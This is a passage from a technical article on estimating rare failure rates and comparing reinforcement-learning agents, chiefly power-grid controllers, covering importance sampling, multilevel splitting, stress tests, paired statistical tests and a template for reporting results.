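Choosing weeks in proportion to their share of blackouts, which would mean 2% ordinary weeks and 98% storm weeks, would give exactly the same variance as random testing. Failures in ordinary weeks would be very rare but would each have a weight of 49, so the estimate would jump whenever one occurred. With only 1% ordinary weeks, the variance would be about twice that of random testing. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, also warn that a poorly chosen test density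 can be worse than none.

If nothing random happens after the start, each starting condition either always leads to failure or never does. The best test then draws only the starting conditions that lead to failure, in their natural proportions. Renganathan and Booth show that a single episode of this test would give the exact failure rate. Nobody can run it directly, because calculating the weight given to each episode requires already knowing the failure rate, but many methods try to approximate it.

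Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions from the usual distribution and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They counted how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% probability. This guided test needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. To determine the true rates, they had run 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

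Finding a failure of the humanoid took only 33 episodes, but estimating its failure rate took 15,000. An estimate has to cover every important way of failing, while a search needs to find only one weak spot. If the predictor misses an important way of failing, most tests will underestimate the failure rate, and the few that happen to include such a failure will greatly overestimate it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. One safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing, is to run a random test of the same size alongside the guided one and use the random test's estimate if that test finds several failures.

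The guided test also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so they could not be ranked. The version chosen with the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so taking the final version would also have been a poor choice.

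### Reaching failure in stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't need data from weaker agents. It divides the path to a rare failure into likelier stages and spends most of the computing time on episodes that have already come close. On a power grid, the stages might be a line above 90% of its limit, a line above its full limit, a disconnected line and a blackout. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, describes a version with fixed levels:

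1. Start $M$ episodes and run each until it reaches the first level or the horizon. Save the complete state of the simulator whenever an episode reaches the level.
2. Draw $M$ of the saved states at random, with repeats allowed, and continue each with new random events until it reaches the next level or the horizon.
3. Repeat this until the last level, which is failure.

If $S_k$ episodes get through stage $k$, the estimated failure rate is the product of the shares:

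$$\hat P = \frac{S_1}{M}\cdot\frac{S_2}{M}\cdots\frac{S_K}{M}$$

Suppose each of the four stages has a 10% chance, so the failure rate is one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is about 19% of the failure rate, according to an approximation that López gives. Random testing would need about 278,000 full episodes to match the precision of these 4,000 partial ones. The real error is likely to be larger because the approximation ignores the similarity between copies of the same saved state.

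The evaluator has to space the levels so that runs reach the next one reasonably often, since a stage that only one run in 1,000 gets through is still hard to measure, but very small steps add computation. Gozzo (2025), in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, explains a method that sets the levels automatically. It scores each episode by how close it came to failure, discards the lowest-scoring episodes and replaces them with copies of randomly chosen higher-scoring ones. Each copy starts from the moment when the original episode first passed the highest discarded score, then continues with new random events. If the program replaces 10 of 100 episodes in each round, it estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the final share of failures by 0.9 for every round.

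Gozzo notes that the estimate is unbiased even if the score predicts failure poorly, but its variance can then be large. The paper applies the method to finance, where it cut computation by a factor of up to 200 when pricing options that rarely pay out. A grid agent may benefit less, because splitting helps little when there are no intermediate stages before a failure. Some blackouts follow hours of rising line loads, but others come within minutes of a single disconnection.

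The simulator must also be able to restart from a saved state with new random events, the step that Prasad's first audit missed. If the scenario fixes everything in advance and the policy is deterministic, splitting can search only across scenarios, by making small changes to the most dangerous ones, a method engineers call subset simulation. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving systems, practitioners already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

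López also suggests continuing each saved state under several policies and comparing how often each policy reaches the next level. In a grid test, this would show which agent is best at rescuing a grid already in trouble. It wouldn't show which agent has the lowest failure rate overall, because the saved states all come from one agent's episodes and another agent might never have reached them.

### Newer methods

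Uesato and colleagues chose only how an episode starts. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also control what happens at every later step, using a neural network that makes certain disturbances more likely depending on the current state. In a test with an upright pendulum, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. It found failures on both sides, whereas 200 random runs found none. Training also rewards near failures, so the network can improve before it has found many real ones.

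An episode's importance weight is the product of the weights of all its steps, so small differences between long episodes can produce enormous differences in weight. If a test makes the disturbance at each step 1% more likely than in operation, the weight after a one-week grid episode of 2,016 steps is about one in 500 million. Delecki and colleagues got more accurate estimates than older methods on four simulated systems, but their results don't establish that the method would work over a week of grid operation.

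The search can also settle on one kind of failure and miss the rest. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine staged levels with several test densities that adapt separately, so that each can cover a different failure region. On a mathematical benchmark with three failure regions and a failure rate of about 0.35%, their method had a typical error of 3% of the true rate when it used six densities with 200 samples each per round. An existing method with the same settings had an error of 37%. When the new method used only two densities for the three regions, its error rose to 21%. Evaluators rarely know in advance how many regions there are, so using too many densities is safer than using too few.

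Renganathan and Booth address the same risk by always drawing some conditions from the original distribution. Their method fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next conditions and counts every simulation towards the final estimate. They aim for hundreds of simulations instead of thousands. They prove that the method finds every failure region if testing continues indefinitely, but this doesn't guarantee that a few hundred simulations will find them all.

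Most of these methods have been tried only on simplified systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, however, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which puts the failure rate below about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

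Two guided searches did find collisions. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely errors that cause a crash, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Most of these collisions followed a single pattern, and they required errors much less likely than those in the random runs. The other search trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from errors about as likely as those in the random runs. Each search also used at least 1,000 earlier episodes for training, which should be counted when comparing its 300 runs with the 2,000 random ones. Adaptive stress testing is better for quickly showing that a problem exists, while the generative model gives developers a better idea of what might happen on the road.

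### Certifying a set of starting conditions

A developer may want to claim that an agent is safe from every starting condition in a given set. Engineers often calculate this set from a simplified model, so the real system may fail from some of the conditions in it. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use guided tests to calculate an upper bound on how often such failures occur.

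Their method first learns where in the set failures are likely. The test then draws a share $a$ of its conditions from that region and the rest from the normal distribution. No importance weight can exceed $1/(1-a)$, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the result. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true failure rate satisfies

$$P \le \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-a}$$

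where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root too, but the proof gives the version above.)

In one experiment, a car had to brake behind another. The set of supposedly safe distances and speeds had been calculated for hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the test allowed only 3. The car failed from 0.845% of the starting conditions, which lay in a small region near the edge of the set. The guided bound approached this rate faster than the standard one. The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights, where the learned region missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the guided bound was 1.38% and the standard bound 1.43%, with a true rate of about 1.37%.

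The formula is less useful for very rare failures. If half the conditions come from the suspect region, then after 1,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.7% for the guided test and 0.3% for an ordinary random test. Even if the learned region were perfect, the guided bound would be tighter only in tests long enough for random testing to find about 100 failures. For shorter tests, guided search can still find failures for developers to fix, and a separate random test can supply the bound.

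### Stress tests for grid agents

Grid operators have long tested their plans against fixed lists of outages. They write N-1 for the loss of any one component and N-k for the loss of k at once. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) tests a learned agent this way on a 14-substation grid with 20 lines. It tries every combination of one to five lost lines, raises the load by 25% and adds an opponent that can disconnect further lines at every step. This opponent is harsher than the usual Grid2Op adversary, which attacks once a day.

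The results are averages over all combinations, apparently in steps survived out of 100.

| Lines lost at the start | Combinations | With the agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 190 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The agent clearly helps, and the comparison with an unassisted grid shows how severe the test was. But the main reason to test a complete list is to find the worst scenario, and the averages don't show it. The lowest average with the agent is 95.10, for the loss of a single line. The average over 20 outages would be exactly 95.10 if the agent survived all 100 steps in 19 of them and failed after two steps in the other. If so, losing one particular line causes a blackout almost immediately, and an operator would need to know which line it is. A table of failed combinations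 would be more useful than the averages.

Testing every combination of lines soon becomes impractical on larger grids. The 118-substation grid has 186 lines, which form about 17,000 pairs, a million sets of three and 1.8 billion sets of five. An evaluator can test all the pairs and use a guided search for the larger sets.

Grid agents can also fail because they receive wrong information. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) alter only the measurements the agent sees and leave the simulated grid unchanged. They define robustness as the ability to maintain performance under such disturbances, and resilience as the ability to recover when performance drops. Their measures of robustness include the number of steps before the grid fails, the loss of reward and how often the disturbance changes the agent's decision. For resilience, they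 compare the agent's reward with that of an undisturbed run and measure how long it takes to reach its lowest point, how long it takes to recover and how much is lost in total.

One agent ran on the 14-substation grid in 35 episodes of up to four weeks, with three kinds of disturbance. The first was random faults that set a measurement to zero or added an error to it, for about half an hour on average. The second was a program that changed the measurements at every step by up to 10% to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive. The third was a program that used reinforcement learning to decide when to interfere and which measurements to change.

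With a 20% chance of a new random fault at each step, the agent survived for about 95% as long as it did without faults. Survival also stayed above 90% under the constant small changes, but fell below 30% under the learned attack. The learned attack changed 53 decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 when a new random fault occurred at every step. Much of the damage therefore probably came from the attack's timing.

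Testing with random faults alone would have made this agent look robust. But the result under the learned attack may overstate the danger, because the attack could replace measurements with zero or a very large number, and a simple data check might catch such values before they reached the agent.

The resilience measures can also be misleading. The learned attack caused the earliest blackouts but the fewest drops in reward, 0.38 per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.62 for the constant small changes. Drops and slow recoveries can't occur after an episode ends, so evaluators should report resilience together with survival.

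### Unrealistic and unsurvivable cases

Developers often object that the failures an adversary finds would never happen in practice, or that no agent could have prevented them. Both objections can be justified. A search may combine a storm, a cyberattack and five broken lines, and an agent shouldn't lose its approval for failing to cope with all of them at once.

Importance weights answer the first complaint when the evaluator knows how likely the conditions are, because a failure that requires an extremely unlikely combination adds almost nothing to the estimated failure rate. Uesato and colleagues drew all their starting conditions from the same distribution as random testing, so their search found only cases that random testing could also have produced. But the weights are only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. Warner and colleagues based the errors in their truck test on an assumed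 limit for sensor accuracy, not on measurements from a real sensor, so their results show that certain errors can cause collisions, but they can't be converted into a collision rate on real roads.

Probabilities are less helpful for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows about a weakness will aim for it, however rarely it would come up by chance. The evaluator can instead set a limit on what the attacker can do, such as changing three measurements by at most 10%, and report the worst result found within that limit.

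The evaluator can address the second complaint by rerunning each failed episode with other agents, or with a slow search through many possible actions, to estimate the best achievable result. If any rerun survives, the failure was avoidable. Uesato and colleagues built a similar check into their test by taking the humanoid's starting poses from successful runs of a different agent. If no rerun survives, the case may be impossible or the alternatives may have been too weak, as with the test weeks that no agent finished in the 2020 grid competition.

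The comparison should also start early enough to include the agent's own mistakes. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions from their second search as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. But on average, collisions crossed that threshold only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might still have avoided some of them by braking earlier. Similarly, a grid can be beyond rescue an hour before a blackout because of a change the agent made the day before.

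A search that knows in advance when each line will fail has information that no real agent could have, so its success shows that a solution existed, but not that the agent should have found it. A fairer comparison gives the alternative the same observations as the agent and repeats the episode with different future events. Failures that remain unavoidable still belong in the blackout rate that an operator uses for planning, because consumers lose power either way.

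## Comparing agents and writing up the results

In the three-week grid test, the distilled decision tree completed 59 of 100 episodes and the neural controller completed 37. If the two sets of episodes had nothing in common, the standard error of the 22-point difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{100} + \frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{100}} \approx 0.069$$

which gives an approximate 95% interval of 9 to 35 points. But both controllers ran the same 100 scenarios, and a comparison within each scenario can be more precise.

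### The same scenarios and seeds

Some weeks are hard for every agent. If two agents run different weeks, one may get more of the hard ones, and this possibility makes the unpaired interval wider. If they run the same weeks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's in each week, which removes much of the effect of the week's difficulty. The standard error of the average difference is then $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences.

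Jacob, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks*, compared two agents that restore supply after line outages. In the first of three test sets, the new agent had an average reward of 0.463 over 100 outages and the baseline 0.392, both with a standard deviation of about 0.57. If the two agents' rewards are treated as unrelated samples, the confidence interval for the difference is about −0.09 to 0.23, so it is unclear which agent is better. But the new agent did better in 83 of the 100 outages. If the agents were equally good, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than one test in a billion. In the other two test sets, the new agent did better 82 and 87 times.

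A count of wins doesn't show how much better or worse the new agent did on each outage, so the outages where it did worse could still include its worst failures. In this study, the reward is −1 whenever the power-flow computation fails, and the table of averages doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

Two agents tested with the same seed can still face different random events. The adversary that Omnes and colleagues designed is more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, so agents that route power differently may face different attacks. Fixing the attack schedule in advance solves this problem. A policy that draws random numbers from the simulator's generator also changes every later random event, which can be avoided by giving the policy a separate generator.

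Evaluators should also check for duplicate test situations. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a study of robot planning, reports that 200 of the 750 situations in each task repeated an earlier one. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the 618 situations left after filtering included only 454 distinct ones.

### Paired tests for failure counts

McNemar's test compares two agents' failures over the same scenarios. It ignores the scenarios that both agents completed or both failed, since these don't favour either one. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios that only the first agent completed and $c$ the number that only the second completed. If the agents were equally reliable, each of these $b+c$ scenarios would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For $b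 \ne c$,

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

An exact test needs the results for each scenario, because the totals of 59 and 37 fix only the difference, $b-c=22$. At one extreme, the tree completed every scenario that the neural controller did, so $b=22$ and $c=0$, the p-value is about one in two million, and the interval for the difference is about 14 to 30 points. At the other extreme, the two controllers completed no scenarios in common, so $b=59$ and $c=37$, the p-value is about 0.03, and the interval is about 3 to 41 points. The tree's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck however the results are paired, but its size is uncertain.

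*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* also tested a random forest, which combines 100 decision trees. The forest and the single tree each completed 59 episodes, and their total survival differed by two steps out of about 472,800. An unpaired interval for the difference in completion rates would still run from −14 to +14 percentage points. A paired comparison would probably show that the two controllers fail in almost exactly the same places.

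A large p-value from a small test doesn't show that two agents are equally safe. If agents A and B ran the same 100 weeks, B failed in five that A completed and A failed in none, so the p-value is 0.0625. By the usual 5% threshold, a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference in blackouts", although B may fail in as many as 11% of weeks. The report should give the counts and an interval for each failure rate.

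When each scenario has several repeats, the evaluator should average each agent's repeats before pairing. *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of language-model agents, does this for 82 tasks because pairing individual runs would overstate the significance of differences. *PonderPounce-WM* (2026) averages three repeats of each of 800 robot test episodes and then resamples the 800 paired differences. Its best configuration was ahead by 7.4 percentage points, with an interval of 4.8 to 10.2. The paper notes that this interval does not cover variation between training seeds.

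For scores, a sign-flip test works much like McNemar's. If two agents are equally good, each paired difference could equally have had the opposite sign. The p-value is the fraction of all possible sign combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) uses this test on ten matched factory scenarios. Ten pairs have 1,024 sign combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

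With fewer pairs, a test may be unable to detect any difference. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) compares agents over seven seeds with a related test, whose smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016. The study makes 24 such comparisons and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 24 to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. The corrected value therefore can't be below 0.375, however large the differences are. A comparison would need at least ten seeds to reach 0.05 after correction.

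Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow better practice than most in *PowerZooJax*, a set of simulated power-system tasks. They train each method with five seeds, publish bootstrap intervals across those seeds, use sign-flip tests on matched episodes and repeat the evaluation under stress. But one of their results shows why the unit of comparison matters. In a market where companies bid to sell electricity, trained bidders earned an average of £395,000 a day, while a fixed mark-up rule earned £303,000. The sign-flip test on 150 matched episodes gave a p-value below 0.0001, yet the interval for the trained bidders across training seeds ran from £291,000 to £500,000, which includes the fixed rule's result. The test treats the 30 episodes from each training seed as independent, so the p-value greatly overstates the evidence that a sixth training run would beat the rule.

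### Comparing survival curves

The log-rank test compares whole survival curves, including when the failures happened. In each interval $j$, it asks how many of the $d_j$ failures would belong to the first agent if both agents had the same hazard. If $n_{1j}$ and $n_{2j}$ episodes are still running and $n_j$ is their sum, the expected number is $e_j = d_j n_{1j}/n_j$. The test adds up the differences from the actual numbers $d_{1j}$ and divides by their standard deviation:

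$$Z = \frac{\sum_j (d_{1j}-e_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j}}, \qquad v_j = \frac{d_j\,n_{1j}\,n_{2j}\,(n_j-d_j)}{n_j^2\,(n_j-1)}$$

The weekly counts from the distillation study are enough for an approximate version. With equal hazards, the neural controller would have had 21.5, 14.7 and 12.3 failures in the three weeks, or 48.5 in total. It had 63, which gives a $Z$ of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001.

That calculation ignores the pairing. With one run per agent, a version that compares agents only within each scenario reduces to counting which agent failed first. The log-rank test is also unreliable with few failures. For B's five blackouts against none for A, it gives a p-value of about 0.02, while the exact test gives 0.06. It can also miss a real difference if the survival curves cross, because an early advantage for one agent cancels a late advantage for the other.

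A difference in restricted mean survival time is easier to interpret because it is measured in steps or days. The tree lasted 844 steps longer than the neural controller on average. Reward closely tracked survival in that study, so the published standard deviations of reward can be used to calculate a rough unpaired interval for the difference of 280 to 1,410 steps, or one to five days. With results for each scenario, an evaluator could resample the paired differences instead. The horizon must be the same for both agents and fixed in advance, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can pick the point where the gap is widest.

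### When the measures disagree

In another task from Pan and colleagues, an agent schedules 54 generators on a 118-bus grid for a day, in half-hour steps. The cheapest method in this task was also the least safe.

| Method | Cost per day | Steps with an overload | Steps with too little reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 1.0% |
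| PPO with safety penalties | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 0% |

The evaluator can first set a minimum safety requirement, then rank the agents that meet it by average performance. With a limit of 6% on overloads and no reserve shortfalls, PPO with safety penalties ranks first. With a limit of 5%, only the last method passes. No method meets the benchmark's own limit of zero, so the evaluator should report that none qualifies. The requirement should also cover stressed conditions. When Pan and colleagues reduced the line ratings to 85%, overloads rose to 15.6% for PPO with safety penalties but only to 5.0% with all generators on.

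If nobody has the authority to set a limit, the report can state how much it costs to avoid overloads. Moving from PPO to the version with safety penalties costs an extra £1.92 million a day and avoids overloads in about 14 half-hours, or £135,000 for each. Turning on all generators avoids roughly one more, for another £840,000. The operator can then decide how much avoiding an overload is worth, a judgment that would be hidden in the weights of a single combined score.

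An agent should pass only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below the limit. If the limit is 5% at 95% confidence, agent A passes because its upper bound is 3.0%, and B does not pass because its upper bound is 10.2%. If the limit is 1%, B fails because even the lower end of its interval is 1.6%, but A's result is inconclusive. A would need 299 weeks without a blackout to pass.

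Testing more candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If ten agents all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. Raising the confidence level for each agent to 99.5% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but the shortest test for a 5% limit then takes 104 weeks without a failure instead of 59. The winner's average is also likely to be too high, because lucky agents tend to rank higher. A second test on new scenarios corrects this.

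Composite safety scores also need checking. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines safety cost as 0.9 times the overload rate plus 0.1 times the rate of voltage violations. On a 36-bus grid, an agent guided by physical rules had the lowest reported safety cost, 0.52, but also the shortest survival, 514 steps. The paper's own agent had a cost of 0.88 and survived for 1,028 steps. An operator would probably prefer the second agent, since a blackout is worse than a brief overload. The gap in safety is also smaller than reported, because the published rates give the first agent a cost of 0.80, not 0.52. On the 118-bus grid, the same recalculation moves a method called ACE from third place to last among five.

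### How data and tuning change the winner

The result of even a careful comparison can depend on choices made before the test. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* examines these choices for algorithms that learn from recorded data without practising in the environment. The study used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets from robotics, navigation and Atari games. It found that which algorithm appears best depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget.

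An algorithm called ACT ranked first across the 57 continuous-control datasets. The researchers then drew thousands of smaller benchmarks at random from these datasets. An algorithm other than ACT came first on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap in 24.7% of draws with ten datasets and 15.5% of draws with 20. By searching through the draws, they found a clear win for each of ACT, DT and BCQ on a different benchmark of 10 to 12 datasets. A developer who picks the test scenarios after seeing the results could likewise change which agent wins, intentionally or not.

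Within some groups of tasks, the ranking depended on the metric. On simulated walking and running robots, IQL came first on some measures and ACT on others. Rankings also transferred poorly between datasets recorded from people, from scripted controllers and from trained agents, so a pooled ranking is a poor guide to how agents rank on any one of these sources. This is a reason to publish grid test results by season and by type of disturbance.

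Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. Results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between training seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations. Most of the improvement on continuous-control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A new method tuned for 50 trials can therefore beat an old one with default settings even if the old one is better when both are tuned, and running more seeds doesn't correct this. Among the best quarter of settings, however, results varied about as much between seeds as between settings, so seeds matter more once tuning is thorough.

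The study is about average performance, mostly in robotics and games, so its percentages don't carry over to blackout rates on a grid. Grid evaluations should still follow its advice to report the search range, number of trials and selection rule for every method, and to rerun the baselines under the same conditions instead of copying their scores from earlier papers.

### How grid papers from 2026 report results

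*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) reports average reward, average steps survived and decision time over five test weeks of 2,017 steps. On the 14-substation grid, the agent completed all five weeks, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. On a 36-substation grid, it survived for 1,774 steps on average. That average could come from one blackout at about step 800 or from a blackout in every week about 20 hours before the end, and reporting the number of failures would distinguish the two.

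A weak baseline can make an improvement look larger. On the 118-substation grid, Dogoulis and Cordy report that their agent lasted 284% more steps than PPO. PPO lasted less than ten hours on average, and their agent lasted 36 hours of a 168-hour week. They also report that an existing specialised agent lasted 60 hours. Similarly, the distillation study describes the rise from 37 to 59 completions as a 59.5% relative improvement, though the same result is a 35% reduction in failures.

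The 98.43% that Zetto and colleagues call "peak survivability" is the average share of steps survived, which is easy to mistake for the share of episodes completed. The average loss was 127 steps with a standard deviation of 515, so at least about 6% of episodes must have failed, because $127^2/(127^2+515^2)$ is 0.057. This bound is approximate because the published figures average four training runs. Reporting each run's peak also gives an agent an advantage, which developers can avoid by selecting the policy on one set of scenarios and testing it on another.

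Tuning may also have contributed. The search-based agent reached 98.4% with the best of six reward functions, but 92.8% with its original one, close to the 91.8% of the strongest PPO agent in the comparison. The results don't show how much PPO would have gained from the same search over reward functions.

Zhang and colleagues average their results over ten test episodes and give no spread in their results tables. They describe the tests as 864 steps long, yet report an average survival of 1,028 steps. Their settings list maximum lengths of both 864 and 2,016, so a reader can't tell whether 1,028 steps is about half of an episode or longer than a full one.

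*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) compares ten ways of describing the grid to a neural network, plus a plain network, under the same training budget. It reports the mean and standard deviation over five training seeds. It also gives both the share of episodes completed and the share of steps survived, which together show how early the failures came. The best two representations completed nearly the same share of episodes (96.7% and 96.2%), but the first lost 0.7% of steps and the second lost 2.4%. Dividing the share of steps lost by the share of episodes failed shows that the average failure came about 79% of the way through an episode for the first and only 37% for the second.

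The third-place result needs more caution. The method has a completion rate of 95.2% with a standard deviation of 0.0, which makes it look the most consistent of all, but a footnote explains that two of its five training runs failed numerically and that the figures use only the other three. If the failed runs counted as zero, the average would be 57%, the lowest in the table. Counting them as zero may be too harsh, because a developer would notice a crashed training run and start another. Leaving out the crashes is reasonable for an operator who deploys one finished, tested policy, but two failures in five attempts may be the most important result in the row for someone choosing a training method. Degenkolb and colleagues disclose the exclusion, so readers can make either calculation.

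### A reporting template

The template below fits on one page. The example assumes that A and B each come from one training run and that each ran once on the same 100 randomly drawn weeks. It also assumes that B's blackouts come after about 318 steps, or 26 hours. That survival time gives a score of 4 under the simplified L2RPN formula when the do-nothing agent lasts 229 steps.

| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
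|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | Blackout: the grid no longer meets total demand | Same |
| Horizon | 2,016 steps (one week) | Same |
| Training runs | 1 | 1 |
| Scenarios and rollouts | 100 weeks, one rollout each | Same weeks and test seeds |
| Failures, with 95% interval | 0 of 100 (0% to 3.6%) | 5 of 100 (1.6% to 11.3%) |
| Requirement: below 5% at 95% confidence | Met (upper bound 3.0%) | Not met (upper bound 10.2%) |
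| Weeks in which only this agent failed | 0 | 5 (exact McNemar p = 0.06) |
| Survival curve | 100% throughout | 100% until step 318, then 95% |
| Restricted mean survival time | 2,016 steps | 1,931 steps |
| 5% quantile of score | 80 | 4 |
| 5% CVaR of score | 80 | 4 |
| Worst scenarios and causes | No failures | Five blackout weeks, each with its date and cause |
| Mean score | 80 | 80 |
| Median score | 80 | 84 |
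| Excluded runs | None | None |

A real report would plot the survival curves and state what caused each blackout, since the invented example doesn't give the causes. It would also state the simulator version and settings, the tuning budget and how the developers selected the policy. If they excluded any runs, it would give the number, the reason and the result with those runs counted as failures. If they trained the agent several times, it would give a separate failure count for each resulting policy.

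The evaluator should publish a file with one row per episode, listing the training run, scenario, test seed, last step, reason for stopping and score. For 100 episodes, the file takes up a few kilobytes and lets readers run paired tests, change the tail level or apply their own penalty for a blackout.
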